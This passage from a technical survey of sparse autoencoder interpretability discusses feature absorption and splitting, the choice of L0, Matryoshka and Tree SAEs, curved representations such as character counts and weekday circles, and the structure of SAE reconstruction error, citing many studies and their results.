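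The difference matters less to someone with labels, because a probe can learn from labelled examples that latent 1085 also indicates the letter S. Someone browsing the SAE without labels would have to discover this for "short" and for every other word with its own latent. If there were hundreds of such words, a probe limited to a handful of latents would miss many cases even with labels.

Absorption alone can't explain every failure of the Gemma Scope latents. It explains why latents miss words, but not why an S latent fires on words that start with T, which happens more often when L0 is high. Real SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, so some information about the letter may be in the reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues trained sparse probes on at most 15 latents, so their results don't show how well a probe on all of them would have done.

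### Measuring splitting and absorption

A letter latent can also miss words because the SAE has divided the letter between latents in a more orderly way. In one layer-0 SAE, latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and latent 7657 on tokens starting with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues consider this feature splitting fairly harmless, since a person can easily identify both latents. Bussmann and colleagues worry more about it, because a general concept that the model may use no longer has its own latent.

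To measure splitting, Chanin and colleagues train probes on the best latent, the best two, the best three and so on. If adding a latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count that latent as part of the split. For the letter L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08 and later ones by less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent raised it much. Splitting was more common in SAEs with a low L0.

They then measure absorption for each letter as follows:

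1. Find all the letter's main latents with the splitting test.
2. Collect the words that the activation probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample of 200.
3. Estimate how much setting each active latent to zero would lower the model's score for the correct letter relative to the others. A gradient-based approximation makes this faster than testing every latent separately.
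4. Count the word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine of more than 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.0.
5. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number of words starting with that letter that the probe classified correctly.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and a smaller number they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, two other small language models. Shi and colleagues report that average rates in the main collection reached about 0.35. Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0, but it had no clear relation to layer.

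The true rate is probably higher. The test misses words on which several latents share the letter's direction, and it excludes partial absorption because it requires the main latents to be completely inactive. However, Shi and colleagues note that the test uses hand-set thresholds and has no estimate of how often it miscounts words. Chanin and colleagues say that a range of thresholds gives similar results.

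The test also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then, attention heads have copied the letter from the word to the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer, so changing the activation at the word no longer affects that answer.

An alternative avoids this limit by measuring how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. If p is that direction and latent j has value zⱼ and dictionary direction dⱼ, its share is

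zⱼ(dⱼ · p) / (x · p)

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a test of this kind on GPT-2. It counts a case as full absorption when the main latents are practically zero and another latent supplies at least 40% of the activation's component along p. This version works at any layer and takes less compute, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the latent's contribution.

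*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) treats two-letter beginnings such as "st" as specific cases of a letter, and reports absorption on 35% of a letter's tokens. It also proposes a measure that needs no probe, which counts a token as absorbed if all the letter's main latents are inactive but another latent that fires mostly on words starting with that letter is active. This is the weakest evidence of the three, because the active latent may track something else about the word and contain little of the letter's direction.

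None of these rates has a well-established margin of error. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) measured how much several common SAE scores change when the same test is repeated with a new random seed. It left out absorption because that score diagnoses one particular fault rather than measuring overall quality.

### When L0 is too low

Absorption uses fewer latents, so an obvious response is to allow more by raising L0. But the choice of L0 can cause a different error, in which latents mix features that tend to occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studied this error with orthogonal artificial features.

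In their smallest experiment, each of five features was present 40% of the time, so two were present on average. The first feature tended to appear with each of the other four, which were otherwise unrelated. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five features. The researchers then lowered L0 to 1.8 and started training from the correct solution. Training moved the SAE away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each acquired some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended to be absent when the others were present, their latents acquired a negative amount of its direction instead.

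Suppose, as a simplified case, that an SAE has a latent for feature A but none for feature B. B is present on 50% of tokens with A and on 30% of tokens without it. To minimise squared error, the SAE should add 0.5 times B's direction when A is present and 0.3 times otherwise. The decoder's constant offset can supply the 0.3 on every token, and A's latent can add the other 0.2 if its direction tilts towards B. If the percentages were swapped, A's latent would tilt away from B by 0.2.

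Language contains many features that rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that acquires a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

They also trained SAEs on 50 features, 11 of which were present on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, every latent was a mixture of features. With an L0 of 18, some latents were mixtures but many were correct, so in this experiment it was safer to set L0 too high than too low.

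At an L0 of 5, the SAE with mixed latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, while one built from the true features had an error of 4.88, so choosing between them by reconstruction error at that L0 would have meant rejecting the correct dictionary.

Mixing and absorption can look similar because both can add a general feature's direction to a more specific latent. Absorption reduces the number or size of active latents without changing the reconstruction, and it stops the general latent from activating in particular cases. Mixing instead reduces reconstruction error when there are too few active latents to represent everything. It requires only a correlation between features, and it doesn't guarantee that another latent carries the missing information. In the simplified case, A's latent gives some information about how likely B is, but the SAE no longer records whether B is present.

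The two problems can also occur together. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 artificial features, although this design has no sparsity penalty. On average, 2.14 features were present, but the SAE could use only two latents. With absorption, it needed only 1.90, which fits the limit. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the SAE would still have used absorption with a higher limit.

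To find the right L0 without knowing the true features, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how strongly activations overlap with dictionary directions that should be inactive. A direction for a single absent feature should have almost no overlap with the activation, while a direction that mixes several features will often overlap with one that is present. In the experiment with 50 features, this overlap was smallest at the correct L0 of 11. On Gemma 2 2B, the L0 chosen this way matched the one at which probes on a few latents did best. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

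This is useful evidence about how to choose L0, but BatchTopK's failure in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* showed that a correct setting isn't enough. Shi and colleagues also warn that a language model may itself combine correlated features. A mixed latent would then describe the model accurately, even though it doesn't match a person's list of separate concepts.

### Matryoshka and Tree SAEs

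Changing the training method can reduce absorption more directly. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first group of latents has to reconstruct each activation without the others. Suppose the general latent from the numerical example is in the first group and the specific latent is in a later one. On a token with both features, the first group's squared error is 2 if the general latent doesn't fire and 1 if it does. Training therefore favors having the general latent fire on every case, whatever the specific latent does.

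Bussmann and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents in five nested groups, the smallest of which had 2,048. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Explained variance | 72% | 70% |

The improvement is large for a loss of two percentage points in explained variance. Training also took about 50% longer. At higher values of L0, the language model predicted text about equally well from either SAE's reconstruction, so the lost variance seems to have had little effect on its predictions.

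The nested groups also changed the effect of width. In ordinary SAEs, adding latents lets more words have one of their own, and each of these word latents can create another exception in a letter latent. Dorrell shows that this process can continue as long as the data remain varied. If an activation needs two latents with different directions, a new latent pointing straight at the activation can reconstruct it with a smaller total value. When Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Matryoshka SAEs held steady or improved on almost every measure as they grew, while other designs often got worse.

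A narrower ordinary SAE isn't a good solution either. Shi and colleagues describe the opposite problem, feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents merges correlated features to reduce its reconstruction error. The smallest groups of a Matryoshka SAE are themselves narrow dictionaries, so they may have the same problem. Nesting also can't prevent absorption between two latents in the same group. Because training imposes an order from general to specific, finding that order in the latents isn't evidence that the language model uses it.

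*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the relation between general and specific latents into the SAE by assigning most latents a parent and letting them fire only when that parent is also firing. A "short" latent under a "starts with S" latent could therefore no longer replace its parent completely. Partial absorption would still be possible, because the parent has to be active but can fire weakly.

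On GPT-2 small, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had less than ordinary TopK SAEs. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations more accurately than either. Their main drawback is that more of their latents never fire, because a latent is useless if its parent is rarely active or unrelated to it. Cao, Nhat and colleagues reduce this problem by periodically moving inactive latents to new parents. Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed the activations most accurately but had more absorption than TopK SAEs. They had also combined accurate reconstruction with poor latents on artificial data.

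Two latents can fire together without having related meanings. Cao, Nhat and colleagues found a latent for words such as "today" and "morning" that also fired weakly on political words. Another latent responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", so it appeared to be a specific case of the time latent. The researchers therefore also check whether both dictionary directions align with a probe for the specific concept. Some of the pairs in their own trees fail this check.

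### Beyond spelling

Most of the measured evidence for absorption comes from first letters, but Bussmann and colleagues give an example of the same pattern with word meanings, from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which now had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had specific latents for both names, but its general latent still fired on them. This is a chosen example, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs.

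*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* extends the letter test to families of related concepts in GPT-2. The main difficulty with such tests is finding labels as reliable as spelling, because the model's representation of a concept may cover different cases from people's definition of it.

Absorption may also affect the board-game results. When the Othello latent for a line of white discs fires, it implies the contents of each square in the line, just as "short" implies S. A latent for a single square could therefore fail to fire whenever the line latent fires, which would lower coverage even though the board could still be recovered from several latents. Karvonen and colleagues' scores are consistent with this explanation, but also with an SAE that never learned the single squares.

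Sparsity can also favour a general latent at the expense of specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word "absorption" for this case, in which a latent for "fruit" replaces separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear". Suppose k specific features are present, each active latent costs λ, and using only the general latent adds a squared error of α² for each specific feature. The general latent alone costs λ + kα², while the specific latents cost kλ. The general latent is cheaper when

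λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two features and α = 0.5, this happens when λ is above 0.5. In all 30 settings that Zhang and colleagues tested on artificial data, the change occurred within 15% of the predicted value. The SAE does lose information in this case, because the details that distinguish an apple from a pear stay in the residual.

First letters may be unusually prone to the kind of absorption that Chanin and colleagues measured, because a word always has the same first letter and many words are common enough to have their own latent. A single word rarely determines a broader property, such as whether a statement is deceptive. The experiment in which the specific feature sometimes appeared alone suggests that when the relation is looser, the general latent activates more weakly but doesn't always stop activating. However, that experiment used only four artificial features.

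## Known quantities that vary continuously, such as the number of characters in a line

A single latent could in principle represent whether a word starts with S, because the answer is yes or no. The number of characters on the current line can take many closely spaced values, so a yes-or-no latent can't represent it. If a network stored this count along one direction, a single latent could still represent it by how strongly it fires. But trained networks often seem to store such quantities along a curve. An SAE can only add up fixed directions, so it has to approximate the curve with several latents that each respond to part of it.

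### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails and source code often have lines of limited width. To predict where a line will break, a language model needs to know how many characters the line already holds. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks this count. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters, so that a program could compute the count at every token.

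A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count. This doesn't mean that the model stores the count along a straight line, because position along a curve can also correlate well with a single direction. The average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95% of the variance among these averages.

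A curve that bends through a few dimensions can represent 150 character counts with vectors of similar length, while keeping neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish. A straight line would need either very long vectors for the high counts or tiny gaps between neighbours. A separate perpendicular direction for every count would take up 150 dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE whose latents can cover several layers at once. Ten of its 10 million latents tracked the number of characters in the line. For example, one fired at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, and two or three latents usually fired together.

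To test how much of the curve these ten latents captured, the researchers reconstructed the activations from them alone and averaged the results for each count. The new curve stayed close to the original, with slight kinks near the latents' own directions. The researchers didn't quantify the match, and averages hide errors on individual tokens, so the result shows that ten latents can approximate the curve but not how much information about the count they lose. A probe on the ten latents would have measured that loss, because its error could be compared with the typical error of 5 characters for probes on the full activation.

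The curve also explains how the model uses the count. The model represents the line width on a similar curve, which it stores at the line breaks. Certain attention heads rotate the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. These heads then attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. The same rotation works for every width, but describing it in terms of latents takes a long table of interactions between count latents and width latents. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of understanding such a table a "complexity tax".

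T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated parts of the study with public models and SAEs. In Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-2, the 20 latents that varied most with the count peaked at positions spread over almost the whole line. In Llama and Gemma, the directions of the selected latents spanned nearly all of the curve. This is a weaker test than Gurnee and colleagues' reconstruction, because the directions could span the curve even if the latents fired on the wrong tokens. Every line had the same limit of 150 characters, so the experiment can't distinguish latents that track the number of characters used from latents that track the number remaining.

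### Weekdays and months in a circle

Some quantities, such as the day of the week, repeat in a cycle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used SAEs to search for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped latents with similar dictionary directions, reconstructed activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes. In GPT-2 small, the reconstructions from one group formed a circle with the seven days of the week in order. Other groups gave circles for the months and for the years of the twentieth century.

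"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" counts a shape as a single feature only if no rotation separates it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would fail this test if they varied independently. A circle passes because a point's horizontal coordinate limits its vertical coordinate to at most two values.

Mistral 7B uses its circular representation of the weekdays to answer questions such as what day comes two days after Monday. Engels and colleagues moved the activation to another day's point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. The circle they had found through SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted using weekday labels. At layer 8, the new answer outscored the old one by an average of 2.01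 with the SAE circle and 2.58 with the fitted one. The SAE had therefore kept most of the information the model used, although no single latent represented the cycle.

It is less clear that the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues found that the words "very early" or "very late" moved a weekday's activation towards the day before or after, which suggested that the gaps between days represented the time of day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, dispute this reading. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases about the weather moved it about as far as clock times did. Pushing the activation halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while an equal push in a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours.

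Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle. They acknowledge that a variable with only seven values may be unusually likely to behave this way. If they are right, an SAE with one latent per weekday could be complete for the day of the week, although it would not show the order of the days. The character count is a harder test because it has no small set of natural divisions.

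### Tiling a circle

Suppose a network stores an angle as a point on a circle of radius 1, and all angles are equally common. Suppose also that an SAE has 8 latents with evenly spaced directions, and only one can fire at a time. The latent nearest to the point fires, so each latent covers a 45° arc, an arrangement researchers call tiling. The firing latent's direction is never more than 22.5° from the true angle. With 16 latents, each arc is 22.5° wide and the largest error is 11.25°.

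| | 8 latents | 16 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Largest angular error | 22.5° | 11.25° |
| Explained variance, if the active latent takes its best value | 95.0% | 98.7% |
| Information about θ from which latent fires | 3 bits | 4 bits |
| Cosine similarity of neighbouring latents | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Best single latent's F1 for "θ is in this quarter of the circle" | 0.67 | 0.40 |

Adding latents improves the approximation but lowers the score of the best single latent. In the last row, the quarter covers a whole number of arcs, so the best latent always has perfect precision, but its recall drops from a half to a quarter. A coverage score based on such questions would rank the more accurate SAE lower.

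Neither SAE has a latent for θ itself. Listing the latents gives 8 or 16 descriptions of separate ranges. Because only one latent fires at a time, the list looks the same as one for unrelated categories, such as breeds of dog. The evidence that these latents belong to one variable is in the relations between them, such as the similar directions of neighbours.

If two latents can fire together, four latents, one at each end of two perpendicular axes, are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. A sparsity penalty still favours finer tiling. When the two nearest latents reconstruct each point perfectly, their values sum to an average of 1.27 with 4 latents, 1.05 with 8 and 1.01 with 16. Each additional latent lowers the loss a little, even though the reconstruction is already perfect.

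### Whether curves use up the dictionary

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, found this gradual improvement when they trained ReLU SAEs on a circle. They worried that a large SAE might keep adding latents to a few common curves instead of learning rarer features. In their model, feature i is present on a share pᵢ of activations and contributes a loss Lᵢ(nᵢ) when it has nᵢ latents. Training divides N latents among the features to minimise

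p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

Suppose the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to i^−(1+α), and the loss on each feature falls as n^−β, where n is the number of latents assigned to it. If β is smaller than α, the number of features with at least one latent grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)), where N is the total number of latents. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, which are within the paper's rough estimates, an SAE with ten times as many latents would find only about five times as many features. In one simulation where only the most common feature was a curve, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

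The model assumes that each latent serves one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular spaces. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their results suggest otherwise. When they let the points vary in distance from the centre, as the weekday activations do, SAEs stopped improving after about two latents per dimension.

The fixed threshold of a ReLU latent probably contributes to this. The latent fires whenever its reading passes that threshold, so it covers a wider range of angles at larger radii. A latent that covers 22.5° on either side of its direction at radius 1 covers about 62° at radius 2. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Projecting Assumptions* that each encoder suits only some shapes. ReLU and JumpReLU latents work best for features that a flat boundary can separate from the rest. TopK latents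 compete with one another, which suits features that differ in angle, but a fixed k doesn't adapt to features that need different numbers of dimensions.

Gurnee and colleagues' counting study also gives some reassurance, because dictionaries of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges. The larger ones did not simply use narrower ranges. There was some splitting of another kind, in which several latents covered the same range of counts but responded most strongly at different line widths.

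### Finding the latents that belong together

If a curve is spread over several latents, an analyst needs a way to find the whole group. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) tested for such groups first on artificial activations made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and helices, with four shapes present at a time. They call the best case capture, in which a small fixed group of latents spans a shape and fires at every point on it. TopK SAEs came closest to this when about four latents could fire. When more could fire, many overlapping latents responded to each point, and no small group could reconstruct the shape.

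Five designs of SAE for Llama 3.1 8B showed the same dilution. Reconstruction of known variables such as temperature and colour kept improving as the researchers added latents, well beyond the number of dimensions each variable occupied. When the variable was the calendar year, some latents fired on every tenth year, tracking the last digit, while others tracked the decade.

Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents without labels by fitting a statistical model of which latents fire together. The model gives each pair a coupling that is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after accounting for all the other latents. Strong couplings of either sign suggest a shared variable, so the method can also detect tiles that never fire together. It clearly separated the latents for colours, weekdays and temperature, which grouping by the similarity of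 dictionary directions did not do.

Engels and colleagues had found the weekday circle using the same similarity between latents' directions. The circle example shows how both results are possible, since neighbouring latents have similar directions when many latents tile the circle finely, but not when there are only four at right angles. The comparison by Bhalla and colleagues was also small, using labels to choose three latents for each of three variables.

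An SAE can use several latents for one thing even when they don't trace a curve. Vision models divide an image into patches and compute an activation for each, and an SAE may use different latents for different parts of the same staircase. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, attribute this to a loss that treats each patch separately and so would stay the same if the patches were shuffled. They added a term that encourages neighbouring patches to share latents. On artificial data, the modified SAEs recovered the planted concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On a real vision model, their latents were more coherent, but they reconstructed fine spatial detail less well.

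### Reading the value and noticing the variable

Even if a probe trained on labelled data can read the count from the ten latents, an analyst without labels first has to realise that the model counts characters. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and made little progress, partly because they didn't know that the model represents the line width separately from the current count. The latents then pointed them to both variables.

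The researchers found dozens of latents related to line breaks, but couldn't tell them apart by reading the texts that activated them. They could distinguish them only by running them on artificial texts with controlled line widths. T-Tech found a similar problem with automatically generated descriptions of latents, which often sounded plausible but missed the latents' role in counting.

Automatic searches for groups have the same difficulty at a larger scale. Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how strongly each resembled a single multi-dimensional feature. Weekdays came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so an analyst working down the list would have found all three fairly soon. The ranking combined two scores, and another reasonable way of combining them moved months down to 105th. The researchers recognised these groups because they already knew sequences such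 as the order of the months, and they could not say whether other high-scoring groups represented variables they had failed to interpret.

Bhalla and colleagues' search recovered temperature, colour and political bias. It also found a group that seems to track how uncertain a scientific measurement is, though there were no labels to confirm this. These results are encouraging, but none of these studies measured how often an analyst who didn't know the variable in advance would find it.

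## What the reconstruction leaves out

Bhalla and colleagues' search can find a variable only if the latents encode it. Anything the SAE fails to reproduce is in the residual error, e(x) = x − x̂, which has no units or descriptions to inspect. Researchers measure this error, or "dark matter", using largely unrelated methods.

### Three quantities called dark matter

The most common measure of dark matter is unexplained variance, the fraction of the variance in a model's activations that the SAE's reconstruction doesn't capture. Shi and colleagues cite Anthropic's SAEs for a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. These SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance at each of three sizes, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

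Another measure comes from circuit tracing, in which researchers draw a graph of how units inside a model influence one another and the output. The units are latents of transcoders, relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input. The graph also includes error nodes, which add back whatever the transcoders miss. The replacement score is the share of influence, weighted by strength, that travels from the input to the output without passing through an error node. In a 2025 Anthropic study of an 18-layer model, separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.37. A cross-layer transcoder of the same total size, whose latents can contribute to several later layers, scored 0.61, which means 39% of the influence still passed through error nodes.

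Researchers sometimes instead count the prompts they can explain. When Anthropic's researchers applied circuit tracing to Claude 3.5 Haiku, they got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They described this figure as their own judgement and hard to quantify.

We can't convert these numbers into one another. The replacement score, for example, depends on path length. The 18-layer study also reported the share of influence that avoids error nodes at a single step, which was 0.78 for the separate transcoders and 0.80 for the cross-layer one. The average path had 3.7 steps for the separate transcoders and 2.3 for the cross-layer one. If every step were equally likely to avoid an error node, the replacement scores would be about 0.78^3.7 = 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 = 0.60, close to the reported values. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from shorter paths,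 since the individual steps are hardly more complete.

None of the three measures shows how well an SAE captures a particular variable. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) recount in *Resurrecting the Salmon* that Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest SAE trained on it, with 34 million latents, had latents for only about 60% of them. The explained variance doesn't show which boroughs lack a latent, or whether other latents together still identify them.

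### Predicting the error from the activation

If the residual were random noise, losing it would matter little. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark showed that it has a good deal of structure. They used public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and collected about 247,000 activations from ordinary text. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage, because SAEs reconstruct early tokens unusually well. On 150,000 of the activations they fitted two linear regressions:

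‖e‖² ≈ a · x + constant

e ≈ Bx + constant

The first regression predicts the size of the error, and the second predicts the error vector. On the remaining activations, the first explained 70 to 95% of the variance in the size of the error, depending on the model, layer and SAE. The second explained 15 to 72% of the variance in the error vector, and less for SAEs with more latents or a higher L0. Shi and colleagues add that the second figure is an average over the entries of the vector, weighted equally regardless of how much each entry varies. It therefore only approximates the share of the total error that a linear map can predict.

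The error is a fixed function of x, so a sufficiently powerful predictor could always compute it exactly. The interesting part is how much a linear one can do. Recall the binary variable V that equals 1 on half of all inputs and has its own direction in x, in an SAE that rebuilds everything else perfectly. The third column gives the share of the error's variance that a regression on V can explain:

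| What the SAE does with V | Error along V's direction | Linear share of the error | Information about V missing from the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no latent for V | V | 100% | 1.00 bit |
| Has a latent that always fires, but at 80% strength | 0.2V | 100% | 0.00 bits |
| Has a latent that misses 20% of V = 1 cases | 1 on the missed cases, otherwise 0 | 11% | 0.39 bits |

An SAE leaves a linear error both when it never learned a feature and when it learned the feature but shrank it. If a latent fires on only some of the cases it should, the error is mostly nonlinear. The share of the error that is linear therefore gives some information about the kind of mistake, but very little about how much the latents have lost.

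Engels, Smith and Tegmark checked whether shrinkage could explain their result. The reconstructions from Google's SAEs were about 10% shorter than the activations. If the regression had only learned to undo this, its predicted errors would have had a cosine similarity near 1 with the activations, but the similarity was about 0.5. This rules out uniform shrinkage as the main cause. Uneven shrinkage, with some latents much too weak and others nearly right, could still explain part of the linear error.

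Token identity, the number of active latents, the length of the activation vector and the model's prediction loss all predicted the size of the error less accurately than the full activation did, except in the first few layers, where token identity was the better predictor.

### Linear and nonlinear error

The second regression splits the residual into a linear part, Bx, and a remainder that Engels, Smith and Tegmark call nonlinear error. They ran three tests of whether the two parts differ in kind.

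One test again used the size of a vector. Suppose a vector is a sum of perpendicular features, each with a fixed strength whenever it is present. Each feature adds a fixed amount to the squared length, so a linear regression can predict the squared length exactly. For real activations, the regression predicted it almost perfectly. Across 329 SAEs, the regression also worked well for the linear error but notably worse for the nonlinear error, which suggests that the nonlinear error contains fewer unlearned features.

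Another test used new SAEs trained on the linear and nonlinear errors of an existing SAE for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, where the two errors were about equally large. The SAE trained on the linear error left 54% of the variance unexplained, and the one trained on the nonlinear error left 59%. Automatic descriptions of the latents were also about five percentage points more accurate for the linear error. Both differences favour the same interpretation, but they are small for two kinds of error that are supposed to be fundamentally different.

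The last test measured how well a language model predicts text when x̂ replaces x. The replacement makes its predictions worse, and the experimenters added back one part of the error at a time to see how much of the lost performance it restored. Each part restored performance roughly in proportion to its size. The nonlinear error therefore affects the model's predictions, even if it contains few features that an SAE could learn.

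To explain these results, they propose that the residual has three ingredients:

e = features the SAE never learned + a dense component + errors the SAE introduced

The dense component is anything in the activation that isn't a sparse sum of directions. The linear error would consist mostly of the dense component and features the autoencoder hasn't learned, and the nonlinear error mostly of errors the autoencoder introduces, such as wrong latent values.

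They tested this proposal on artificial data made from an SAE's own reconstructions, whose features are known exactly. They added noise to the data to imitate a dense component, and to the SAE's output to imitate errors introduced by the SAE. The regressions estimated both amounts well, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.90. But when they built the data from 100,000 random directions, the method gave misleading estimates even without noise. So the split is reliable on data that resemble an SAE's output, but it is unclear how closely real activations resemble it.

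The encoder doesn't seem to be the main source of introduced errors. When Engels, Smith and Tegmark kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with gradient pursuit, which searches step by step for a good sparse code, the unexplained variance fell by only 3 to 5% and the nonlinear error hardly changed. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also found, on artificial data, that a better search couldn't make up for a poor dictionary. SAEs on the components that feed into the layer predicted a little more of the error, explaining 6 to 10% of the total and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear part.

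### Larger SAEs struggle on the same tokens

Using a larger dictionary, an obvious remedy for unlearned features, leaves mostly the same tokens badly reconstructed. Engels, Smith and Tegmark could predict a larger SAE's errors well by multiplying a small SAE's squared error on each token by a single constant. The linear part of the error shrank as the dictionary grew, while the nonlinear part stayed about the same, even on individual tokens.

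For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with an L0 of about 60, Shi and colleagues give the fitted relation between unexplained variance and the number of latents d:

unexplained variance = 0.186 + 2.708 · d^(−0.317)

This gives about 0.31 for 16,384 latents and 0.22 for 1,048,576, so a 64-fold increase removes less than a third of the error. The constant suggests that about 19% would remain no matter how large the SAE became.

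However, nobody has trained an SAE in this series large enough to observe that floor. A curve with no constant at all, 0.705 · d^(−0.084), passes through the same two values and is hard to tell apart from the fit in between:

| Number of latents | Fit with a constant | Curve without a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| About 17 million | 0.20 | 0.17 |
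| About 1 billion | 0.19 | 0.12 |

Within the measured range, the curves differ by only about 0.01. L0 also affects the error, and it varied slightly across the SAEs used for the fit because the experimenters had to use the available SAE with L0 closest to 60 at each size. Even if the constant is real, it applies to one layer at one level of sparsity. At some other layers, the nonlinear error fell somewhat as the SAEs grew.

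Gao and colleagues provide some independent support for a floor. They also needed a constant to fit their results, and they suspected that activations contain a noise-like component. When they trained SAEs on pure Gaussian noise, the error fell with an exponent of only about −0.04, compared with −0.26 on activations from GPT-2 small. If part of an activation does behave like noise, adding latents would barely reduce the error from that part. Shi and colleagues consider the origin of the constant unresolved.

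### Circuits without their error terms

When we know a variable's true value, we can test what the model loses without the SAE's reconstruction error. Marks and colleagues ran this test on sparse feature circuits, which are graphs of SAE latents and error terms that perform a task. One task was to choose a verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate". The verb has to agree with "girls", so the known variable is whether the subject is singular or plural. When they removed the error terms from the activations passed between layers, the circuits largely stopped working.

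*What is the functional role of SAE errors*, a report from an AI Safety Camp project, repeats the experiment on Gemma 2 2B. It measures how much of the model's performance a circuit C retains:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one, M is the full model, and ∅ is the model with every unit in the graph set to its average value. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full model. The measure is unstable when the model's confidence is low, because the denominator is then close to zero. Keeping only the 16,433 of 50,538 sentences with high model confidence lowered the faithfulness of one circuit of about 1,000 units from 0.83 to 0.53.

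On these sentences, faithfulness fell to 0.13 when the researchers set the error terms at the last word to their averages in all but the last two layers. When they then restored about 25 latents around layers 18 and 19 to their original values, it rose to between 0.75 and 0.85. So the errors mattered mainly because those later latents depend on them. Removing the errors in a few neighbouring early layers had little effect on faithfulness, but removing them throughout layers 11 to 18 lowered it to about 0.3.

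The errors in those layers might contain features that the SAEs never learned. The researchers favour the idea that the model assembles the "plural subject" feature over several layers, and that each SAE does not detect the unfinished versions. A more mundane possibility is that x̂ is unlike the inputs the later layers usually receive, so those layers malfunction regardless of the information it contains.

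Unfamiliar inputs can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers copied error terms from a sentence whose subject had the opposite number, the model's preference moved towards the other verb form. The error terms therefore carry the subject's number in a form that the model uses. This doesn't establish that the latents lack it, since weakly firing latents would have the same effect. A reader discussing the report suggested restoring the linear and nonlinear errors separately, which would help distinguish unlearned features from errors that the SAE introduced.

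### Why variance is a poor guide to importance

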